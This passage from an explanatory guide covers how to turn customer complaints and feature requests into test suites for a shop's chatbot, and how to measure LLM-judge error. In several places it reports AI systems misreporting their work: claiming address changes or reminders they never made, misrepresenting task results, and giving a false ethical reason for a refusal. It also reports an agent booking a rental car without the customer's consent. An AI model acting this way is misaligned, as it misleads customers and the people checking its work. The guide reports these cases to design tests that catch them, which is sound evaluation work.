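| Replayed messages | The user's side | Messages may not fit the new answers | 35.0% |
| Simulated user | Only the goal and the facts | The simulated user may not behave like a real one | 36.5% |

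The averages are close, with eight cases between the top and bottom rows, but the verdicts on individual cases were much less stable. Chen and colleagues picked cases that one model passed and another failed, and gave the failing model the passing model's conversation up to the last answer. It then passed 62.5% of the time. Conversely, a model that had passed failed 60.4% of the time when given a failing model's history. No verdicts changed when models were given a history from their own earlier runs, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the effect.

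*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du et al., 2026) found a smaller effect with chatbots that play fictional characters. The researchers took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the character's side to be better or worse. Four other models then continued each version. Their scores rose by about 0.21 on a five-point scale with the better history and fell by about 0.13 with the worse one.

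For a regression suite, this means a history full of the old version's mistakes makes a new version look worse than it is, while a history of good answers can hide the new version's faults. The engineer can avoid most of this trouble by cutting the history just before the first failure, which the reviewer has already marked during error analysis. If the assistant misread the jacket size in its fourth answer, the history should end with the customer's fourth message. A history that includes the mistake instead tests whether the assistant notices and corrects an earlier error, which may deserve its own case.

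When nobody can tell which turn went wrong, an experiment may help. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse when it received the instructions bit by bit than all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged.", replayed the user's later messages, and compared the final scores. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score.

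That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because each conversation had about six replies to try and a rerun can improve by luck. A control on one model, which replayed conversations without edits, showed that editing helped more than rerunning alone. But most single replacements changed nothing. Across 2,973 conversations, most of them not chosen for having gone wrong, replacing all the earlier replies at once raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is therefore useful for finding which turn caused a conversation to fail, but it does little to improve conversations in general.

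### How faithful are simulated users?

A simulated user avoids messages that don't fit the conversation, but its results carry over to customers only if it behaves like them. Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service that checks whether the right changes end up in a database.

The largest comparison of human and simulated customers is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and ran 31 models as simulated customers on the same tasks, all with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

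The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers tended to supply all the details at once, while a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

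Simulated users can also make the assistant look worse than it does with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. With Americans, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The first gap is partly due to grouping tasks by their simulated results, because an assistant that fails a task in all five simulated runs may still succeed in a sixth. Grouping doesn't explain the drop on the 60% tasks as easily.

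Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the simulator moved the assistant's success rate by up to nine points. Simulated results were furthest from real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A shop that relies on simulation could miss that some of its customers get worse service.

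People in both studies were acting out a task, and someone told to return a jacket won't lose interest in returning it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used conversations between real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and an automated sales agent. At chosen points, a model wrote the customer's next message from the conversation so far, and another model classified both the real and simulated messages. Among people who ended up not buying, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulation was nearly accurate for those who did buy. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made it more negative overall, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

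*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) has the most relevant result for the refund complaint. It uses real conversations in which the assistant had explicitly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% objected after a disagreement and 8.2% after an agreement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, objected 27.1% of the time in both situations.

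Luna seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken belief, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Other models Huang tried varied their reactions with the assistant's stance more as people did, though most objected far too often. Models made all the judgments in the study, including which beliefs were mistaken, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

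The refund customer believed the wrong promise. A simulated customer that knows the real 30-day limit may correct the assistant, which then apologises, and the test result doesn't show the fault. The engineer can reduce this risk by leaving the limit out of the simulated customer's instructions.

Zhu and colleagues built better simulators by training a separate model on each of five people's messages, about 1,000 per person. A judge asked to pick out the human reply chose the trained model's 56% of the time (about as often as by guessing), compared with 18% for an ordinary prompted model. A shop won't have 1,000 messages from one customer, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses profiles of different users, which need much less data.

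It is also hard to tell when a simulator has improved. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained on real users' messages made assistants look worse, and takes this as a sign of realism. Zhou and colleagues also found that the assistant succeeded less often with four such specialised models than with people, but they attribute this to the models' trouble following their assigned role.

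They recommend running the whole suite with simulated users, having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and checking that the conclusions agree. For a single complaint, a fixed conversation history that stops before the first failure is usually enough. The shop needs a simulated user when the fault develops over the whole conversation, such as when an assistant keeps asking for details the customer has already given.

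### Can a model write the test from the complaint?

Programmers turn bug reports into tests, and researchers measure how well models can do this work. A test counts if it fails on the faulty program and passes after the repair.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents turn bug reports into tests, using 340 real reports across eight programming languages. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 65.3% of them, ranging from 82.5% for Python to 50.0% for Java. The agent wrote at least one test that failed on the faulty program in 89.1% of cases, but it wrote one that also passed after the repair in only 79.4%. The success rate is lower because it also requires that none of the agent's tests fail on the repaired program. In about one case in ten, the agent wrote tests that failed on the faulty program but none of them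 passed after the repair, and an engineer who saw only the failure might have accepted them.

Older models did worse, and they were helped by details that customer complaints often lack. In *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models*, Qureshi and Jiang (2025) tested GPT-4o on Java bugs, and it succeeded on 36.5%. The rate fell to 22.4% when they replaced the names of the affected functions with meaningless codes. The most useful parts of a report were sample test code, function names and error traces, while plain descriptions of the problem contributed little. A complaint such as "You told me 60 days, then refused my parcel" contains only description, but the shop's trace partly makes up for this by supplying the order record and the page that the assistant read.

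*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 failed attempts to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, made by two tools running on small models. Some tests checked the wrong thing, expected a different format, supplied the wrong input or were based on a misreading of the requirement. When the researchers added guidance about the type of mistake to the bug report, 7 of 11 tests improved.

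AssertFlip, one of those tools, writes a test that passes on the faulty program and then reverses the expected result. *ReProAgent* (2026) also describes this approach, which would suit the shop. For the refund, the model would first write "the answer gives a 60-day limit", confirm that the faulty assistant passes, and then change the test to "the answer must not give a 60-day limit". An answer with a 45-day limit would pass the reversed test, so someone still has to add the correct figure.

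When models write test cases, they get the expected output wrong far more often than the input. *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty tests that a small OpenAI model wrote for standard programming exercises, and in one set attributes 88.9% of them to a wrong expected output and 11.1% to a bad input. The other sets show a similar split. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, compared the expected outputs of two small open models with those of three accepted programs. On inputs where all three programs agreed, the models' outputs matched 27.8% and 50.1% of the time. Larger models should do better, but these figures show why a draft needs checking.

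Taking the expected result from one trusted program is risky because that program may mishandle unusual inputs. Liang and colleagues found that relying on one program made a test-writing method look 9.5 to 14.9 percentage points better than it did when they checked the results against more programs. The shop would make the same mistake if it used the current assistant's answers as its reference answers.

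The fault can also end up in the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to write tests for what a program does rather than what it should do, and that tests written from faulty code found about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. A model that drafts the refund test from the trace would have last year's page in its input and might well put 60 days in the reference answer.

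Giving the model the written requirement seems to help. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports that five models' expected results agreed more with the stated requirement than with the program's behaviour, though the experiment covered only ten bugs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 38 mentioned expected results too weak to catch faults and 11 mentioned ones so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. These counts may not match how often each problem occurs. The most common remedy in the review was to run each drafted test and discard any that rejected behaviour known to be correct. The shop's reference answer allows the same check.

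For the refund case, a model can reasonably draft the rewording, the frozen state and the variants. If it also drafts the criterion, it should work from this year's returns policy without seeing the old answer, and someone from customer service should confirm the figure before the case goes into the suite.

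## How does a feature request become a test case?

The refund test had a right answer before anyone wrote it, because the shop's policy had already set the refund window at 30 days. Suppose another customer writes, "Let me change my delivery address in the chat." The assistant has never been able to do this, so the team has to decide what the right behaviour would be, and it can record that decision as tests.

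The request also names a solution, a new address, but the customer needs the parcel to reach them. They may have typed the wrong house number or be moving. If they will be away for a week, a later delivery date might suit them better. The reason is often in the message. Niu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Feature Request Analysis and Processing*, a survey of 140 studies, that users often explain the context and suggest a solution. When the reason is missing, someone has to ask for it, because the tests depend on it.

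### Separating requests from bug reports

Researchers have sorted app reviews into requests and bug reports for years. *Transfer Learning for Mining Feature Requests and Bug Reports from Tweets* (2021) gives "Since the recent update I cannot upload new files to my account" as a typical problem report and "I would like to be able to assign members to groups" as a typical feature request. One study in Niu and colleagues' survey found that about 23% of app reviews were requests.

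The wording of a message doesn't always show whether it is a bug report or a feature request. "I can't change my address in the chat" is a bug report if the chat offers that feature and a request if it doesn't, so whoever sorts the messages needs a list of what the product can do. A single message can also contain both, as *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) points out.

Language models can do a first sort. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026), five small open models labelled 512 app reviews as feature request, bug report or other. Their average F1 score was 0.59 when the prompt only described the task and 0.68 when it included labelled examples. The best model reached 0.74. Larger models probably do better. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* cites a test in which OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 scored above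 0.85 on 6,000 reviews, though the reviews and categories differed. Published scores can also overstate how well a classifier works in practice. The 2021 study used only comments whose labels the annotators agreed on, which excluded the ambiguous messages that a shop would still have to sort.

### Requests that nobody files

Many people who want a new feature tell the assistant to do the task instead of requesting the feature, and the assistant refuses, pretends to do it or does something else.

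Refusals are the easiest of these to search for. Both *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separate refusals that cite a missing ability from refusals that cite a rule. "I can't change addresses" points to unmet demand, while "I can't give you another customer's address" reflects a limit the shop wants to keep. But the stated reason may be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines a conversation in which a model declined to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when it actually had no internet access.

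A search for refusals would have missed most of the cases in the same study. O'Brien and colleagues looked at WildChat conversations about Python, in which the assistant could only read and write text. They found 450 in which the user seemed to expect an ability the assistant lacked, and 221 of these involved internet access. A text search found an explicit refusal in only 30.7% of the 450. The share was 62.9% when users wanted images or other non-text output, which is hard to fake in text, and 25.3% when they wanted internet access. In other conversations, the model described a web page it hadn't opened or told the user it had set a reminder.

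The text search missed softer admissions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so rates for a current product may differ. Still, the shop should also look for false claims of success. If the assistant writes "I've updated your address" but the trace contains no tool call that could have done it, the engineer has found a serious fault and a customer who wanted the feature.

Repeated attempts are a less reliable sign of demand. Of the users who expected internet access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while nobody came back to ask for images. Perhaps they learned from the visible failure that the assistant couldn't make images. O'Brien and colleagues note that they may also have stopped using the service, in which case the log undercounts demand for the things that fail most obviously.

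Abandoned tasks are harder to find. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Clio system to study 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. They found friction in 49.7%, and users tried to get past it in 78.7% of those conversations. So in about 11% of all conversations (0.497 × 0.213), something went wrong and the user made no visible attempt to recover.

These are places to look for missing features, though friction also includes misunderstandings that users caused. The figures are approximate because the researchers adjusted their labelling prompts until a model matched people on the same ten sample conversations per label. The shop can check what happened next. If a customer asks about an address in the chat and phones about the same order an hour later, the chat didn't meet the customer's need.

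### From messages to intents

An intent is a statement of what someone is trying to achieve. Viswanathan, Rossello and colleagues (2026), who describe Cisco's system for extracting customer intents in *From High Recall to High Utility*, separate it from a completed activity, a next step and a mention of a product. Here is the distinction with messages the shop might receive:

| Message | What it contains |
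| --- | --- |
| "I emailed you my new address yesterday." | A completed activity |
| "Can someone call me about this?" | A next step |
| "It's about the address form." | A product mention |
| "I'm moving on Friday and need the parcel at the new flat." | An intent |

The Cisco system first collects every possible intent, accepting many duplicates, to avoid discarding a useful one too early. Ordinary code removes exact duplicates. The system then turns each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups statements with similar numbers, and has a model write one sentence per group, using only the content of its members. A statement that fits no group stays on its own unless both its text and its keywords closely match an existing group. Each final sentence keeps links to its sources.

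The links matter because merging can still lose a need. In Viswanathan and colleagues' worked example, 15 statements are merged into four. One of the 15, about reducing the harm from application outages, joins a group about monitoring, and the group's final sentence doesn't mention outages. At the shop, merging could likewise reduce "change the address after the parcel has left" to "change the delivery address". The engineer should therefore read the original messages in a group before writing its tests.

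Experts judged 78% of the extracted intents accurate, but their review covered only five customers. Separately, an LLM judge scored the output 93.5% for consistency with the input text and 37.4% for agreement with a reference answer. An intent can therefore be consistent with the input text and still differ from what an expert would have written.

Models may also invent requirements or reasons. Dąbrowski and colleagues found that their small models sometimes added requirements that no review contained. Their own illustration turns the review "add dark mode" into a statement that the user wants to read comfortably in poor light, but the reviewer gave no reason and may have wanted to save battery. A team that tested the feature against the invented reason could build the wrong thing.

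### Do requests come only from vocal customers?

Few users give feedback, so a list of requests shows what the most motivated customers want. Some ways of ranking requests make this bias worse. A simple method is to let users vote, while another in Niu and colleagues' survey considers how often a request occurs, the user's rating, negative emotion and words such as "must". The last two criteria give more weight to requests from annoyed or insistent customers.

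Niu and colleagues cite a strong correlation between the number of requests and how often developers respond as support for using demand to set priorities. But developers might respond to volume even if it were a poor guide to need. The survey also warns that popularity can hide critical but less visible features and doesn't account for the cost and time of building a feature.

Counting people instead of messages removes some of the distortion, since one customer may write five times, and a random sample of conversations removes more. Suppose the shop has 120 requests for a dark colour scheme and 30 for address changes. An engineer reads 500 random conversations and finds ten customers trying to redirect a parcel and one complaining about the bright screen. At that rate, 100,000 conversations a month would include about 2,000 customers who need to redirect a parcel and 200 bothered by the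 screen, which reverses the ranking by requests.

These estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1,000 to 3,700 for parcels and almost zero to 1,100 for the colour scheme. The sample also over-represents needs that people mention to a shop assistant and leaves out customers who gave up on the chat. The team can weight each estimate by harm, as it does when ranking failures, and compare the result with the cost of building the feature.

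### The address-change suite

Before writing tests, the team should check whether the shop already offers what customers want. Niu and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which redundancy was the most common reason for rejecting a request, at 23%. If customers can already change the address on their account page, the assistant may only need to send them there.

Suppose they can't. The engineer collects 40 messages about redirecting parcels. In 18 the customer had made a typing mistake, in 12 they were moving, and in 10 they would be away. The first two groups need a new address on an order. The third group needs another date or a pickup point, so the team leaves those messages for a separate suite.

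Success means that the right order has the address the customer wants, nothing else has changed, and the customer knows the result. The suite also needs cases in which the assistant should change nothing:

| Situation | Address on the order afterwards | What the reply must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong house number, order not yet packed | New | Repeat the saved address |
| Customer is moving and has two open orders, but wants to redirect one | New on that order only | Say which order changed |
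| Parcel is already with the carrier | Old | Say it is too late |
| Someone who isn't logged in gives an order number | Old | Ask them to log in |
| Order comes from an outside seller | Old | Direct them to the seller |
| New address is in a country the shop doesn't serve | Old | Say so |
| Customer only asks whether a change is possible | Old | Say yes and ask for the address |
| Customer gives an address, then says "No, leave it" | Old | Confirm the old address |

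In the last two cases the assistant is allowed to make the change, but the customer hasn't decided to. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in travel planning. Google's Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car although the simulated customer wanted to keep the choice provisional. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first, and it completed the task while respecting the customer's wishes.

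The second case could look like this:

```
id: address-change-02
suite: capability
clock: 2026-11-16 09:30

state:
  logged_in_customer: C-118
  A-3051: owner C-118, not packed, ship_to "14 Mill Lane"
  A-3052: owner C-118, not packed, ship_to "14 Mill Lane"

simulated_customer:
  goal: "Get order A-3051 sent to 9 Harbour Street."
  fact: "The other order is a present for a neighbour
         and should still go to Mill Lane."

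after_the_run:
  - A-3051 has ship_to "9 Harbour Street"
  - every other record is the same as before the run
reply_must:
  - say that A-3051 now has the new address
runs: 5
```

A simulated customer suits this test because the assistant may ask a question before it acts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the test copy of the order system with a copy from before the run. The test fails if the assistant only claims to have made the change, or if it changes both orders.

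The database check isn't enough when the address should stay the same. If the parcel has already left and the assistant replies "Done, I've changed it", the database is correct but the customer is misled, so a grader must also read the reply. Asking customers if they are satisfied wouldn't catch this either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that simulated users often thought failed tasks were complete, sometimes because the agent had misrepresented the result.

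The check also has to cover every record that matters. In one of Deng and colleagues' customer service cases, 17 of 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy was to close the case. A test that checked only whether service was restored would have passed all 17. The customer's manner can also affect the result. On the same 132 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting customers and 72.0% with customers who asked for reasons, partly because such questions could prompt it to hand the case over unnecessarily. The shop's tests should therefore include some customers who ask why they can't change the address.

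No version of the assistant has passed these tests, so the engineer needs another way to show that passing is possible. Someone can make the change by hand in the test copy, write a suitable reply and run the graders on the result.

### Testing both directions

A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, but this one could start at 75%. The current assistant can't change any address, so it passes the database check in the six cases where the address should stay the same. If its replies are also acceptable, it passes those cases overall. The team should report the two groups separately, as 0 of 2 and 6 of 6, and add more cases in which the address should change.

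When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, it wanted Claude to avoid unnecessary searches but still do extensive research when a question called for it. The team wrote tests for questions that need a search, such as the weather, and for questions Claude should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic warns that testing only the first kind could produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

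If all 40 questions in a suite need a search, a model that always searches scores 100%. If 20 need one and 20 don't, that model scores 50%, and so does a model that never searches. Only separate scores for the two kinds of question show which fault the model has.

Anthropic found the balance difficult. It took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests, and the team kept adding examples as new problems came up. Anthropic gives no scores from this work, so it's unclear how much the two-sided tests helped.

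### Disagreements that appear when the tests come first

Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret it differently for unusual cases, and Anthropic recommends writing tests early to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the shop's specification reads, "Customers can change the address until the order ships." The product manager takes this to mean until the carrier collects the parcel, but the warehouse prints the address label when it packs the order, which may be a day earlier. If the assistant changes the address in between, the parcel still goes to the old address even though the database shows the new one.

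A written rule can leave a case undecided without anyone noticing, but a test needs an expected result. To test an order that is packed and waiting, someone must decide whether the assistant refuses the request or the warehouse prints a new label. If the warehouse prints a new label, the test must check the label as well as the database.

Other cases raise questions for other people. Customer service may want changes to be quick, while whoever handles fraud may want an email confirmation, because a thief who gets into an account could redirect its parcels. A model can help find such questions, but the shop's staff still have to answer them. Niu and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o looked for ambiguity in feature requests and wrote clarifying questions.

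Tests written this early will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user. The shop's assistant might similarly cancel an order and place it again with the new address, which would fail the test above because A-3051 would no longer have the expected record. If the customer keeps the same price and delivery date, the team may decide to accept this and change the test. If the customer loses a discount, the test should stay the same, and the assistant needs an instruction not to cancel orders to change an address.

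## How are answers graded, and can the grader be trusted?

The address-change test needs a program to compare the order records and a person or a language model to read the reply. Any of these graders can make mistakes, and the team has to know how often they do before it can rely on a score of 80% as a measure of the product.

### What code, judges and people can each settle

Commey recommends fixed checks for structured output, such as a data record, and people or an LLM judge for open-ended prose. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey roughly estimates that grading 1,000 answers costs $1,000 or more and takes several days with human graders, $10 to $50 and some hours with an LLM judge, and about a cent and a few seconds with an exact text match.

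The shop's complaints need all three:

| Complaint | Grader | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You refunded the wrong order" | Code | The order system shows which order has the refund |
| "The link to the returns form is dead" | Code | A program can open the link |
| "You told me 60 days" | LLM judge that has the right answer | The same mistake can take many wordings |
| "I asked for a person three times" | Code and a judge | Code finds the handover, and the judge decides if the customer asked for one |
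| "The reply was patronising" | LLM judge, checked against several people | People may disagree about tone |
| "My parcel got wet at a neighbour's" | A person | The policy doesn't cover it |

A program that fails every reply containing "60 days" would miss "two months". It would also reject a correct reply explaining that last year's limit was 60 days. A judge can handle both cases, but only if it has the current policy or the reference answer. Judges often check whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the retrieved documents support it. The refund answer was fully grounded in last year's page, so a judge that saw only that page would pass it.

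Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so it doesn't make up a verdict. The shop could send those cases to a person.

### Checking the result or the steps

The refund test checks the reply and the order system, and leaves the assistant free to choose its own steps. Results in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) suggest that a stricter test would flag many runs that look correct. Agents at a simulated support desk had to follow a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, then refund or escalate. A rule that required these steps in sequence caught all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and it accepted all 100 scripted correct runs. But with a real agent, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that Mohammadi's other rules had passed. At that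 rate, a team using it would have to read more than half of its apparently good runs to find out whether anything was wrong.

Checking only the result also has a drawback, because it can miss faults in the steps that led there. If an agent refunds the correct amount without checking eligibility, both the reply and the refund look right. Mohammadi planted faults of this sort, which left the reply unchanged, and gave a judge only the request and the reply. The judge, an open model with 14 billion parameters, flagged 34% to 76% of the faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so it had detected nothing. Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, and caught only 9 of 50 invented promises.

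Many skipped steps show up in the results if the suite contains the right cases. An assistant that never checks eligibility will pass the test with the 20-day-old order but fail the one with the 45-day-old order. A step needs its own check when skipping it is harmful even if the result is right, such as refunding someone without verifying their identity. Anthropic's sample refund test requires a call to the identity tool for a similar reason. At the shop, code can check the trace for a successful identity check before any refund and ignore the sequence of the other steps.

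### One yes-or-no question per failure category

If a judge gives the refund answer 3 out of 5 for helpfulness and someone from customer service gives it 4, nobody can say which of them made a mistake. But the question "Does the answer give a return limit that differs from the current policy?" has a right answer, so the shop can count the judge's errors. When an answer fails this check, the engineer also knows where to look.

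Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of a task and giving partial credit when a task has several parts. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each part gives partial credit without a rating scale. For example, an assistant that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund gets one yes and one no.

Commey notes that people agree more readily when they pick the better of two answers than when they score each one. Comparing answers helps with matters of taste, but the better answer may still be unacceptable, and judges sometimes prefer a polished answer to the corrected one.

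A grader's questions may not cover the faults that occur. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using simulated conversations generated from customer scenarios. A built-in judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring faults, and 15 of them, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling order confirmation, fell outside all three criteria.

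The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described a cart or confirmation problem, but the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes had any effect, because the automatic gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while people found 23 defects.

The "one in five" in the title therefore describes a gate that never used the judge's scores, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge could have done. A question such as "Did the agent place an order that the customer hadn't confirmed?" would have given the notes a proper heading, but the team would still have had to connect the answer to the gate.

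Some narrow questions are harder to grade than others. For *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks, one author reviewed 2,880 decisions by an LLM judge. The reviewer agreed with 95.3% of the verdicts on whether an assistant's unprompted suggestions were grounded, but with only 81.6% of those on whether the suggestions were beneficial.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

Someone from customer service labels 200 refund answers pass or fail, based only on whether each one applies the current limit correctly. A random sample would include too few failures, so the engineer runs the old, faulty version on a range of refund questions to produce more.

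About 20 of the labelled answers go into the judge's prompt as examples. The engineer uses another 80 to improve the prompt, by running the judge, reading each disagreement with the labels and rewording the instructions. The engineer doesn't look at the last 100 until the prompt is finished, because a prompt reworded to fit 80 answers will do better on those than on new ones. If the engineer changes the prompt again after seeing the final results, the shop needs newly labelled answers to test it.

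Suppose the last 100 come out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 answers the person passed | 45 | 5 |
| 50 answers the person failed | 10 | 40 |

The true pass rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 45 of 50, or 0.9. The true fail rate (TNR, for "true negative rate") is the share of bad answers that the judge fails, here 40 of 50, or 0.8. Some papers count a fault as the positive result, which swaps the two names.

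A judge can have a high overall agreement rate with people and still be useless. If 95% of a product's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 95% of the time but never catches a bad one. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports a similar pattern. Fourteen models judged model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They recognised over 96% of the good feedback but caught under 25% of the bad.

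A judge can also fail by flagging correct work. A smaller model in Mohammadi's experiment caught 99% of the planted faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs.

Average scores can be just as misleading, because a judge can come close to the human average while disagreeing with people on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares a GPT-5.4 judge with human raters on a mobile assistant that answers students' policy questions. For groundedness, the judge averaged 1.67 out of 2 and the human raters 1.63, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers (kappa 0.40). For correctness, the judge gave higher scores, averaging 1.44 against 1.24, and agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.14). These figures come from one run of a small Llama model.

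### Correcting the score

Once the shop knows both rates, it can correct the judge's score:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1). Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 passes 80% of 1,000 new answers. The true rate is then (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. As a check, the judge would pass about 771 of the 857 good answers and 29 of the 143 bad ones, which makes 800.

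*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the formula from medical statistics. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result.

With this judge, the uncorrected score is too low when more than two thirds of the answers are good and too high when fewer are. It also understates improvements. A real gain of 10 points would appear as 7, because TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.7. With the rates AICET found, it would appear as about 2.

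The 86% figure is also uncertain because each error rate comes from only 50 answers. Lee and colleagues' method accounts for this and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 100%. With 200 labelled answers of each kind, the interval would be about 80% to 93%.

Alternatively, the shop could have a person read 100 random answers from the new batch. If 86 were good, the interval would be about 78% to 91%, narrower than the interval from using 100 labels to check the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For the same number of human labels, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

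So for a single measurement, reading the answers is often the better use of a person's time. A judge is worth using when the shop reruns its tests on every change and can't have someone read 100 answers each time.

### When the correction makes things worse

That saving depends on the judge's TPR and TNR staying the same across versions, though the formula still works if the share of good answers changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines cases in which TPR and TNR change.

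Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The judge was poor on Qwen's answers, with TPR + TNR − 1 at 0.38, and barely better than chance on Gemma's, at 0.09. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. In mathematics, the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's error rates were closer between the two models. The shared correction still nearly doubled the raw gap, from 4.6 to 8.9 points, again with the wrong model ahead.

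If the shop moves its assistant to another model, it should therefore label some of the new version's answers before comparing corrected scores. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's TPR and TNR for each version, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is inaccurate or its error rates differ between versions.

Another method, PPI++, did better in this test. It starts with the pass rate from a human-labelled sample of one version's answers, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's score on all the answers and its score on the sample. The worse the judge, the smaller the adjustment. For biology, PPI++ picked the right model but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, three times its real size.

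### People change their criteria as they grade

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people revise their standards while they label. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to write checks for a prompt that picks out up to three well-known names from a tweet. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, as code or as a judge prompt. The user marks outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

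Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only while grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, which the tool didn't allow midway. Others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two people first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One person twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

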